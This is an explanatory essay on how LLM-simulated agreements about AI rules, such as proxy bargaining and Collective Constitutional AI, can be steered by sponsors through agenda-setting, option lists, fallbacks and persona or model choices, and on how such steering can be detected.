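# How simulated agreement on AI rules can be manipulated, and how to guard against it

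## What a simulated agreement is and who can steer it

A simulated agreement is a prediction, made with language models, of which rule a group of people would accept. Researchers have proposed using such predictions to decide how AI systems should behave when the people affected want different things. In some versions, a model plays each person, and the models argue or bargain with one another. In others, real people write down their opinions and a model merges them into a single text. The result looks like a fact about what people would accept, and a company or government can then act on it. Several parties can push the result in their favor, sometimes without meaning to.

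The moral idea behind simulated agreement is much older than the technology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, social contract theories hold that if everyone subject to a set of arrangements agrees to them, this shows something about the arrangements, for instance that they are just or legitimate. John Rawls, who revived the tradition in the twentieth century, asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own talents or place in society. T. M. Scanlon let people know who they were, and held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. According to the encyclopedia's *Contractualism* entry, people who reason this way look for terms they can justify to others, while a self-interested bargainer looks for the best deal. Philosophers call views like this contractualist.

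Simulated agreement is an appealing way to set rules for AI because one assistant serves millions of people who disagree. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that a fair process of agreement avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the rest, provided the agreement is free of deception, manipulation and coercion. Anyone who secretly steers the process therefore imposes their own view while everyone appears to have agreed.

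A hypothetical company makes a general-purpose assistant, and users occasionally type something that suggests a crime. The company must decide when the assistant may report them: never (A), only when a life is in danger (B), or for any serious crime (C). The decision affects the users who confide in the assistant, the people a crime might hurt, and the people who fall under suspicion because of a misunderstanding.

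The company could bring a few hundred of them together, brief them and let them argue. But Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that the time and money this takes limit how often, and on what scale, anyone can do it. The company may also have to share sensitive information. To judge option C, people would need to know how often the assistant mistakes a novelist's research for a murder plot, and that figure may be in internal test results that the company would rather not show to competitors or criminals. A language model can read those results in seconds and will not leak them to a journalist. However, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, are concerned about simulated people or publics replacing participation, consent or democratic consultation.

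### Six steps

Most procedures follow the same basic outline. The sponsor, here the company, is the body that commissions and designs the procedure and uses its result.

1. **Frame the question.** The company decides what to ask, who counts as affected and which options to offer.
2. **Build the proxies.** A proxy is a language model that answers or negotiates as a given person or type of person. Someone chooses the model and writes the persona, the description that tells the proxy whom to stand for: a night-shift nurse, say, or a man whom the police once arrested by mistake.
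3. **Collect input.** Real people, the participants, answer questions, sit for interviews or write opinions. Some sponsors skip this and rely on whatever the model absorbed in training; others do it first and build the proxies from the answers.
4. **Negotiate.** The proxies exchange arguments and offers, or one model imagines the whole exchange.
5. **Combine.** An aggregation rule, which may be a vote, an average or a text written by a model, turns many views into one result.
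6. **Announce.** The company reports that people would accept option B, and sets the assistant accordingly.

### Four kinds of procedure

In the first kind a model reasons alone about what the affected people would accept. This is the resource-rational contractualism of Levine and colleagues, who start from a concession: nobody can assemble everyone concerned each time an AI agent has to act. The agent should therefore approximate the agreement, and spend more effort on it when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. Applying a stored rule costs little. Simulating a negotiation, which they call virtual bargaining, costs more, and consulting real people costs most. To make this exact they borrow the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, which picks the arrangement *x* with the largest product of everyone's gains:

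∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is what person *i* gains from *x* compared with having no agreement. The agent then chooses the method *m* with the highest expected product after subtracting the method's own cost, C:

maxₘ E[ ∏ᵢ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

The formula's result depends on which parties are included. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that option B is worth 4 to possible victims and 3 to users, while option C is worth 7 to victims and 1 to users. The formula multiplies these gains, so B wins by 12 to 7. If police investigators are also counted as an affected party, with a gain of 2 from B and 6 from C, then C wins by 42 to 24, even though victims and users value the options exactly as before.

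Levine and colleagues tried the approach on 240 short cases involving AI agents. In half of them, a common rule, such as leaving other people's files alone, blocked something all the parties would welcome. Models that followed rules did badly on that half. Models that simulated a bargain were nearly perfect on both halves but produced far more text, and models that first chose a method fell in between. However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, basing them on the same ideal bargain that the successful prompt told the models to look for. The scores therefore measure agreement with the researchers, not with the parties, about what the parties would accept.

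A second kind gives each person their own proxy. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat representation as making an absent person's preferences present through a stand-in. They consider a stand-in good if the group's decision is, on average, worth the same to those involved as if the person had been there, even if the stand-in uses different words. They trained language models on what British participants had written in small group exercises and concluded that such representatives are feasible.

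In a third kind of procedure, used in those same exercises, a model wrote the group's statement from human opinions. Three to five people each wrote an opinion, the model drafted a consensus, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers tested on a large scale in the United Kingdom, follows the same pattern. This procedure simulates a meeting between real people, who never see one another's words.

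The last kind is so common that few people would call it an agreement. Developers collect human judgments on many examples and train a model to reproduce or predict them, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping chatbots. Levine and colleagues describe this as a store of precedents, in which the model judges a new case by the most similar old ones. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which trained a model on principles that members of the public had voted on, is a similar but more open method. Usually no one announces a vote, but some people's past answers about privacy and informing on others may still determine what the assistant does when a user confesses.

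### Who can steer the result

The sponsor has the most influence because it is involved in every step. A company that fears losing users would prefer option A, and one under pressure from prosecutors would prefer C. Either could get the result it wants by choosing the personas, without falsifying any answers. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue more generally, in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, that once a simulation is used on a political question, authority moves from accountable officials towards the modelling team and whoever hired it.

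Participants control only their own answers, but they may know what the answers are for and exaggerate to sway the result. A privacy campaigner who could live with option B might call it intolerable to pull the average towards A. Outsiders can go further by posing as participants. A lobby group with a language model and a few hundred accounts can submit the same opinion from every account, worded differently each time.

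The models used in a simulation can also skew its result without anyone intending it. Jang and colleagues gave eight policy questions from national surveys to 640 simulated Koreans. With their main model, the shares choosing each side differed from those of the real survey groups by 29 percentage points on average. Across six models, this average ranged from 23 to 31 points. The researchers then had the personas debate in groups of six. On six of seven questions, groups finished with similar splits whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other, or evenly divided. In five of the six models, the evenly divided groups reached nearly the same result even when no agent could see what the others had written, so the debate was mostly not what moved the agents.

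A harder test used a real event, a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens that deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents per model from survey records collected at the start of the process. Before any discussion, 57% of the real panel members who took a side wanted to resume. Among the agents, the share ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After debate, all six models had a majority for halting construction, while the real panel finished at 59% for resuming. The researchers acknowledge that their debate was thinner than the panel's three-day session, and that each agent had only five facts about the person it represented. Fuller profiles might do better, but the 60-point spread between models appeared before any debate, among agents given the same five facts.

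That spread can produce a misleading figure by accident or through manipulation. A sponsor that picks one model in good faith may publish a badly distorted figure, while a sponsor that runs all six and publishes the figure it likes has manipulated the result. Their announcements could be identical. Luo and colleagues warn that simulations do serious harm through honest error as well as misuse, and Bonagiri and colleagues make the same point about models of individual people, which can hurt those people when nobody intends it. In either case, a regulator who relies on the figure, or a user deciding what to tell the assistant, may believe the rule has support that it lacks. Manipulation is harder to catch than honest error, because a manipulator who knows the test will prepare for it. Anyone who notices an accidental bias can also exploit it.

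### A contract nobody signed

An old objection would remain even if the sponsor were honest and the proxies accurate. In 1973 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, wrote of Rawls's imagined agreement that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned its value, no court may make me sell it at that price on Wednesday. The fact that I would have signed a contract is not itself a reason to hold me to it, as my actual signature would have been. Any force the claim has must come from the reasons I would have had for signing. Dworkin allowed an exception for cases like the unconscious patient who would have wanted a blood transfusion, because there the guess is about what the patient wills at that moment. The usual reply accepts much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,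 contemporary theorists treat agreement as a test that reveals which reasons people share, and do not claim that it binds anyone. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, adds that most moral duties, such as the duty not to harm others, never rested on consent.

Under this reply, the company cannot tell a user that she agreed to let the assistant report her, but it can tell her that people in very different positions, herself included, have reason to put a threatened life above a private conversation. She can then weigh that reason. But this works only if the proxies chose option B for reasons that real people hold. If a proxy chose it because of the model's habits, its vote is not evidence about her, even if the vote is right.

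Simulation also adds a problem that the philosophers' version did not have, because the people a proxy represents often do not know it exists. Anyone who reads Rawls can imagine making the choice and object that they would choose differently, as many critics did. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, observe that people in such simulations have no way to "see, sanction, or correct" systems that may affect their lives. Leaving them out is discourteous, and it also removes a check on accuracy. Luo and colleagues argue that a community may spot errors that technical reviewers miss because its members know how the people around them behave. Giving people a right of correction may not be enough, however. On Habermolt, a public platform where people can edit anything their AI agent writes for them, 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. The agents may have been mostly right, or few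 users may have checked.

Even when real people do protest, a sponsor can dismiss them by switching between two questions. The first is whether these people would agree if someone asked them, which a survey could answer. The second is whether they would agree if they were better informed and more impartial. Contract theorists mostly ask the second question, and no survey can settle it. The sponsor can announce the result as though it answered the first question. If a user then objects that she would never accept option B, the sponsor can switch to the second and tell her that a better-informed, more impartial version of her already accepted it.

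## Choosing the question, the parties and the options

A sponsor can settle the result of a simulated agreement before consulting anyone, because it chooses the question, the parties and the options. Philosophers have the same power over the agreements they imagine. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, a situation he calls the "original position". He acknowledged working partly backwards, writing that he wanted to define the original position "so that we get the desired solution".

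R. M. Hare, then the leading moral philosopher in Britain, thought this ruined the argument. In a 1973 review, quoted in Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, he charged that the theory was "tailored at every point to fit Rawls' intuitions". He argued that its conclusions were therefore bound to fit them too, and that Rawls would have altered the theory if they had not. Hare added that people who share an author's intuitions will find the result convincing and mistake their agreement with one another for the truth.

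Rawls's defenders reply that everyone who reasons about ethics adjusts their premises, and that this is legitimate if they do it openly. Rawls called the method reflective equilibrium. A philosopher begins with conditions that seem weak and widely shared, such as that nobody should be able to tailor principles to their own case. She works out what they imply and compares the results with her firm convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust. Where they conflict, she may revise either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this standard practice in moral and political philosophy. Norman Daniels, whose defence Weissbord sets out, added that principles and convictions must also fit a person's wider background theories, so a conviction is not exempt from revision just because Rawls and his readers share it. Rawls also insisted that each condition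 of the original position "can be given supporting grounds", so a reader who finds those grounds weak can reject the condition and the conclusion that depends on it.

This reply gives sponsors a usable standard. A company may adjust its procedure if it can defend each choice with a reason that would still hold if the result had gone the other way. It could defend leaving out option C because the law forbids it, if that is true, but not because option C kept winning. But readers can test Rawls's conditions by thinking them through, whereas nobody outside the company can rerun its simulation without the prompts and the model. The company can also try a hundred versions in an afternoon and publish only one.

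Rawls also admitted that an argument for any conception of justice is always relative to some list of alternatives, and that a different list will generally need a different argument. Voting theory shows how much a sponsor can influence the result just by choosing the list.

### The order of the votes

Suppose the company's proxies are ranking three options: never report (A), report only when a life is in danger (B), and report any serious crime (C). The largest bloc, 35%, cares most about privacy and ranks them A, B, C. Another 33% wants above all to prevent deaths and would rather report too much than nothing, so it ranks them B, C, A. The remaining 32% wants serious crimes reported but doubts that an assistant can tell when someone is about to die. It prefers never reporting to option B, so it ranks them C, A, B.

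The company puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. Every proxy votes honestly.

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 67 to 33 | C beats A, 65 to 35 | C |
| B beats C, 68 to 32 | A beats B, 67 to 33 | A |
| C beats A, 65 to 35 | B beats C, 68 to 32 | B |

Whichever option is left out of the first vote wins. The company can therefore pick its favourite, hold it back, and announce a final majority of about two to one. Every figure in the announcement would be accurate. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

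The trick works only if majority preferences form a circle, and in many electorates they do not. If the last bloc ranked the options C, B, A, then B would beat A by 65 to 35 and C by 68 to 32, so B would win in any order of votes. Whenever everyone sees the options as points on a single scale, here from least to most reporting, and prefers whatever lies nearer their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

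In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this protection mostly disappears once a decision has more than one dimension. A reporting rule has several: how serious the crime must be, how sure the assistant must be, whether it warns the user first, and whether a human checks the report. McKelvey assumed that each voter has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. Except in unusually symmetrical electorates, no policy then beats all the others, and a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. The series can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than the starting one. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the final policy and arrange the votes that lead to it.

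An agenda-setter in a parliament could do this only if they knew what every member wanted and no member looked ahead, both of which are unlikely. A sponsor with proxies is much better placed, because it can privately ask each proxy to compare any two policies, as often as it likes. Proxies that only answer the comparison in front of them will not look ahead.

The political scientist William Riker concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that nobody can safely read a majority result as the will of the people, since another agenda might have produced another result. He later coined "heresthetic" for the art of winning by rearranging the choice instead of changing anyone's mind. In one of his examples, from ancient Rome, a consul had died, possibly killed by his household, and the Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute his freedmen. Pliny the Younger favoured acquittal,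 which had more supporters than either punishment but fewer than both together. He therefore insisted on a single three-way vote instead of the usual procedure of settling guilt before the penalty. The senators who wanted executions realised that acquittal would win such a vote, so they dropped their own proposal and joined those who wanted banishment.

Pliny's opponents could defend themselves because they understood the procedure and were free to change their votes. A proxy instructed to report its person's sincere ranking cannot do this. Some scholars think Riker exaggerated the danger. Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) re-examines Riker's historical cases and argues that hardly any contained a real circle. That argument is less reassuring about simulations than about parliaments, because the sponsor of a simulation also decides who the voters are and how their personas describe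 them.

### Near-duplicates

When each proxy names only its favourite, the sponsor can change the result even if preferences don't form a circle. Suppose the sponsor offers only A and B, and B leads by 60 to 40. It then replaces B with two versions. In one, the assistant reports a danger to life at once, and in the other, a member of staff checks first. B's supporters split evenly between the two versions, so A wins with 40 against 30 for each. The longer list looks more thorough, and a language model can produce dozens of such variants.

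Asking for full rankings solves that problem, since either version of B would beat A by 60 to 40 in a direct vote. But under some ways of counting rankings, adding a near-duplicate of an option can help that option win. Suppose a first place is worth two points and a second place one. The company goes back to a single B and adds a slightly worse copy of A, which is to never report and to advertise the fact. Everyone ranks the copy just below the original. A gets 80 points from the 40 people who favour it and 60 from the 60 who favour B and put A second. A now has 140 points and B has 120. A sponsor that wants A can therefore make it win with the same electorate, by splitting B under one method of counting or copying A under another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can rule out such effects entirely without giving up something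 more basic, such as respect for unanimous preferences.

### What happens if nobody agrees

Bargaining has no agenda of votes, but it has a fallback, meaning what each party gets if the talks fail. Two parties must divide 100 units. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the formula that Levine and colleagues borrow for their simulated agreements, the outcome is the division with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks. If the fallbacks are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first party's share *x* maximises

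(*x* − *d*₁)(100 − *x* − *d*₂)

which gives *x* = (100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2. With fallbacks of 0 and 0, each party gets 50. With fallbacks of 40 and 0, the first party gets 70 and the second 30. In effect each side first takes what it could have had anyway, and then they share the remaining 60 equally. Raising one side's fallback by ten units moves five units to it from the other side, though nobody's wishes have changed.

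Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning on moral grounds. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had used bargaining theory to divide evenings between two neighbours, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. If they fail to agree, both play at once. Matthew prefers that noise to silence, while Luke prefers silence, so Matthew can hold out longer and gets 26 evenings to Luke's 17. In Rawls's view, the calculation rewards Matthew for tolerating the noise and lacks a starting point that anyone could defend as fair.

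For a rule about AI, someone has to write that starting point. If the company's proxies cannot agree, the assistant might stay as it is, the company might decide alone, a regulator might step in, or the company might withdraw the product. In the invented figures used earlier, option B was worth 4 to possible victims and 3 to users, and option C was worth 7 and 1, all measured against no agreement. B won with a score of 4 × 3 = 12, against 7 × 1 = 7 for C. If the company now declares that it will withdraw the assistant unless there is an agreement, and withdrawal would leave users 6 worse off and victims no worse off, any agreement becomes worth 6 more to users. B then scores 4 × 9 = 36 and C scores 7 × 7 = 49, so C wins. Users still prefer B to C by as much as before, but they would now lose more by refusing to agree.

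If the assistant currently reports nobody, leaving it as it is when talks fail makes A the fallback. Users who want A can then get it by refusing every deal, without conceding anything, so this fallback favors them even though it sounds neutral. Rawls's standard applies here too. The company should say which fallback it chose and why, and it needs a better reason than that the product already worked that way when the talks began.

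### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation focused on public input into technology, to let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the experiment grew out of its Alignment Assemblies, an earlier series of attempts to let the public shape AI development. The participants were real people, so a sponsor had fewer ways to steer the result than it would with proxies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports nearly every design choice and the reason for it. The experiment is old by the standards of the field, but this detail makes it useful for seeing how many such choices there are.

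Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company did not track. They admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had brought in more spam. They did not expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required more than having heard of it, so it probably excluded well over 42% of Americans. That would matter for a question like the hypothetical company's, since someone who has never thought about chatbots can still come under suspicion because of what a neighbour typed into one.

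Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers invited them to help pick rules for "our AI Chatbot", which assumed that there would be one. To show what a suitable rule looked like, the researchers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Claude's existing constitution, the list of principles Anthropic used to train it. Huang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since people voted on 275 statements in all. The published lists mostly support this view. Nine of the 21 seeds, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's text, reappear in the final document with light rewording, but seeds about free speech, historical injustice and the needs of marginalised communities do not. Participants evidently felt free to reject the researchers' suggestions. The seeds did control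 the kind of rule people proposed, however. In pilots without them, participants were often confused and suggested rules that the researchers considered out of scope.

Moderation removed far more. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant. This was reasonable in 2023, because a chatbot then had no way to report anything, and changing its constitution would not have given it one. Many assistants can now send email, so that reason no longer applies. If the hypothetical company had copied this moderation policy, it would have deleted option C before anyone could vote on it, and the published result would have shown no demand for reporting crimes.

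The participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, so a typical person judged roughly one in seven of the surviving statements. The researchers then ranked the statements by a score that is high only when both of the opinion groups found by the software tend to agree. With no natural cut-off, they counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-ranked public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half fell below the line. They matched the two documents for technical reasons, since a public constitution of similar length and density was less likely to disrupt the training and was easier to compare with Anthropic's. But this meant that the length of Anthropic's document determined how much of the public's input was kept.

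Finally, they merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded the rest to suit the training method, in which a model compares two possible answers and picks the better one. They tried to change as little as possible, and the rewording was usually harmless. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. But the format turns prohibitions into matters of degree, because the model has to pick an answer even if both are bad. Several people had written that an AI should never control or rule humans, and the final principle was to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans".

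Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles beside the company's own 58. About half of the concepts overlap. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and describes good behaviour more often than bad.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large drop for disability. Human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless the two were. These results suggest that public input need not make a model worse, but they don't establish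 that the model does what the public asked, because the researchers say they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this research.

The public constitution doesn't settle the hypothetical company's question. One principle favours the response that least invades privacy, which points to option A. Another disfavours letting a person come to harm through inaction, which points to B. A third favours the most law-abiding response, which someone who wanted C could cite. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts. Whoever trains the model, or chooses the examples it trains on, therefore has a large influence on what the public's rules mean in practice.

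The experiment does well by the standard that Rawls's defenders set. The researchers gave a reason for almost every choice and published the votes and the code, so a critic who dislikes the cut-off can change it and see which principles drop out.

### How steering shows

A missing option is often the easiest sign to spot, because an outsider can compare the sponsor's list with what people argue about in public. The hypothetical company's list has no option in which the assistant urges the user to call a crisis line or a lawyer without reporting anything. People who would have chosen that have to settle for A or B, so support for one of those looks stronger than it is. If participants could propose options, an outsider could see what the sponsor removed by reading a log of the rejected ones, with reasons.

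Manipulating the order of votes leaves a gap in the published figures. Three options produce only three pairwise results, and a sponsor that has all three but publishes only the final vote omits what a reader needs to see whether the options beat each other in a circle. Near-duplicate options can be detected because the same proxies support them, so merging them and recounting should not change the winner.

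The announcement may not state the fallback, in which case each proxy may have assumed a different one. The sponsor may also name a fallback it would never carry out. Few people would believe that a company would withdraw a profitable assistant because some simulated users failed to agree, so that threat should not sway the simulated users either.

Absent groups are harder to notice because their members usually do not know that the procedure took place. A reader can ask how many people or personas each filter removed and what they had in common. A procedure for agreeing on a rule about reporting crimes would be odd if it included many users and police officers but nobody whom the police had wrongly suspected.

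All of these signs can have innocent causes, and so can a design change partway through. Huang and colleagues added their screening questions after pilots went badly, and they disclosed this. Spam is a reason to change a procedure regardless of how the votes are going. Readers have good reason to be suspicious if a sponsor changed its options, parties or fallback after a trial run and won't disclose the trial's results.

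## Writing the simulated participants

Once the company has fixed its question and options, it builds the proxies. The persona for a night-shift nurse could be four labels (female, 46, university degree, Leeds) or a page about her divorce and the patient she once reported to the police. The company also chooses a model and a language, decides whether the proxy answers questions one at a time or all together, and sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. Six models, three lengths of persona, three languages, four temperatures and two ways of asking make 432 configurations. Different configurations can give different verdicts, and most would be easy to defend.

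The choice of temperature can make a divided group of proxies look unanimous. Suppose a model with the nurse's persona has a 60% chance of choosing option B and a 40% chance of choosing option A. At a temperature of 1, about 60 of 100 identical proxies choose B. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so all 100 choose B. Asking all the questions together can also affect the answers, because the proxy can see its earlier ones. If it has just called privacy sacred, it may choose A to stay consistent.

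Jang and colleagues found that more detailed personas can reverse a survey result without making it more accurate. One of their questions asked whether South Korea should put renewable energy or recycling technology first, and 51% of real respondents chose renewables. With no persona, the model chose renewables every time. With four demographic labels the share was 76%, and with a full life story it was 12%. A sponsor could therefore announce a large majority for either side by choosing the type of persona. Across all eight questions, the average gap from the real survey was 41 percentage points with no persona, 30 with the labels and 31 with the life stories.

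Personas of the same type also answered too much alike. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46 to 47% of the time. Two real people who matched in these ways did so 4 to 8% of the time. Simulating a hundred nurses may therefore add little to simulating one.

### 252 simulations of the same 85 people

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter. The first study used 85 real people who had completed two psychological scales, one measuring belief in a just world (that people generally get what they deserve) and the other comparing their gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated all 85 people in 252 configurations, which combined nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning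 effort, three amounts of personal detail and three ways of asking.

A good simulation should rank the people correctly, reproduce the spread of their scores and recover the correlation between the two scales. That correlation was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The closest configuration, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. No configuration ranked people well, although extensive personal detail helped somewhat. The best correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.40 on one scale and 0.22 on the other.

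Configurations that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another. Those that ranked people better on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at recovering the link between the scales. How well a configuration matched the spread of scores on one scale barely predicted how well it matched the spread on the other.

The human benchmark was small, at 85 people. When Cummins split them at random into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. A typical simulation's correlation differed from the human one by 0.26, so the simulations did about as well as a second small group of humans. But every configuration simulated the same 85 people, so the size of the human sample can't explain why the simulations disagreed with one another. Random variation in the models' answers probably explains little of that disagreement either, since the configurations at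 temperature zero produced the same range of results.

The second study re-examined a well-known success. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 most of a person's answers to a survey about the 2016 US election and had it predict the missing one. The pattern of associations among the simulated answers correlated at 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins repeated the exercise with 500 respondents and 66 configurations, of which 53 produced enough usable data. Some of the others failed because the model refused to guess a person's race, gender or age. The correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

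The best configuration used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full personal information. In the first study, the same configuration had done worse than about three quarters of the configurations at recovering the correlation between the scales. The company therefore can't justify its settings by saying they worked for somebody else's question. Both of Cummins's studies used survey answers, so the size of the effect may differ when proxies negotiate.

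### Trying until one accepts

A sponsor with this much choice can keep trying until it gets the verdict it wants. Suppose each defensible configuration has a 20% chance of finding that people accept option C. If the company commits to one configuration in advance, it has a 20% chance of that result. If it tries ten and their results are independent, the chance that all ten reject C is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance of at least one acceptance is therefore

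1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Even three tries give a 49% chance of finding a configuration that accepts C. The company can then publish that configuration with a truthful description of how it works.

Results from different configurations are rarely independent, and usually this makes the search harder. Suppose the ten configurations are two models at five temperatures each, and temperature never changes the verdict. The company has then made only two distinct tries, and its chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If all ten always agree, its chance is 20%. But a sponsor can also choose configurations that tend to disagree. If the company finds five models with such different leanings that exactly one of them accepts any given proposal, each still has a 20% chance of accepting C, but the company is certain to find one that does. A sponsor who wants to cheat would therefore vary whatever affects the verdict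 most, which is often the model.

Cummins's data contain a real example. Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people at random into two halves and checked whether each simulation configuration came closer to the correlation in one half than the other half did. On average, only 45.4% of the configurations did, but at least one did in 99.7% of the splits. Anyone who published only the best configuration could therefore almost always have claimed that it beat a real sample. The configuration that was most often the best used no personal information, so it wasn't simulating anyone in particular.

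This can happen without anyone intending it. A team gets an odd result from its first configuration and revises the prompt until the answer looks sensible. If the team expected people to accept option B, it will tend to find B sensible. One precaution is to choose the configuration using half of the human data and test it on the rest. When Cummins did this with the 85 people, the chosen configuration missed the correlation by 0.003 in the first half and by 0.381 in the second. The method worked much better with the 500 survey respondents, where the match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The precaution therefore needs a reasonable number of real people, and the sponsor may have hoped to avoid recruiting them. Cummins also recommends publishing the results of all the plausible configurations, which would expose the search.

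### Agreement in English and in Spanish

Cummins's simulated people didn't have to agree on anything, but *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement directly by repeating a well-known experiment with AI agents. In the original experiment, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to choose a principle for distributing income before they knew which income class they would be in, a laboratory version of Rawls's original position. Each group had to be unanimous, and the students' pay depended on the choice. They could choose to maximize the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum for everyone, or the average with a limit on inequality.

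Deck and colleagues told their agents to behave like college students and paid them in imaginary money. They used three of Google's Gemini models in the main run, then tried three Chinese models and three other American ones. They separately varied the language of the personas.

| Number of groups choosing | Highest minimum | Highest average | Average with a guaranteed minimum | Average with limited inequality | No agreement | Total |
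|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| AI, main run | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Other US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| English personas | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Mandarin personas | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Spanish personas | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

The agents and the students had the same favourite principle, which supports using simulation. But the simulation overstated agreement. About 9% of AI groups in the main run failed to agree, compared with 21% of student groups. The choice of model could also change which principle the groups chose. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, which only one student group had done. The models' country of origin may not be the reason, since the comparison had only three models on each side and they differed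 in many other ways.

The effect of language is more troubling for anyone simulating an agreement. When the personas were in English, 4 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 15 when they were in Spanish. If the hypothetical company's users speak Spanish, it has a good reason to write their personas in Spanish, but it can also justify English if the model works best in English. It could therefore choose English because it wants to announce a consensus, or Spanish because it wants to call the public hopelessly divided, and defend either choice on other grounds. The original students were Polish, Canadian and American, so the experiment can't show whether Spanish-speaking people would have disagreed more.

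Deck and colleagues call tuning such choices to get a desired outcome "translation hacking". They made debatable choices themselves. For example, the students could propose their own principles, but the researchers did not let the agents do so because no new principle had emerged in the original experiment. They documented this decision so that others could dispute it.

### Personas that contain the answer

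Whoever writes a persona can also decide the proxy's conclusion in advance. The company may reasonably include a man whom the police once arrested by mistake. But if the persona adds that he therefore distrusts anything that reports people to the police, its writer has already chosen option A for him.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers for instructions like this. It counted an instruction as steering if the simulation could run without it but the reported result would probably disappear. Six language models applied this test and flagged an average of 50.6% of the prompts. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.6 flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 only 27%, and the models agreed only moderately with human judges on a small sample.

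Deleting the suspicious instruction gives firmer evidence. In one simulation of fake news, agents reportedly came to believe what suited them, as people do. The prompt contained the statement that "humans often exhibit confirmation bias" and an instruction to show a similar tendency, which some agents repeated word for word in their reasoning. When researchers removed this text, the share of agents who believed the fake news at the end fell from 56% to 33%. An outsider who has the company's prompts can run the same check by deleting the line about distrust and seeing whether option A still wins.

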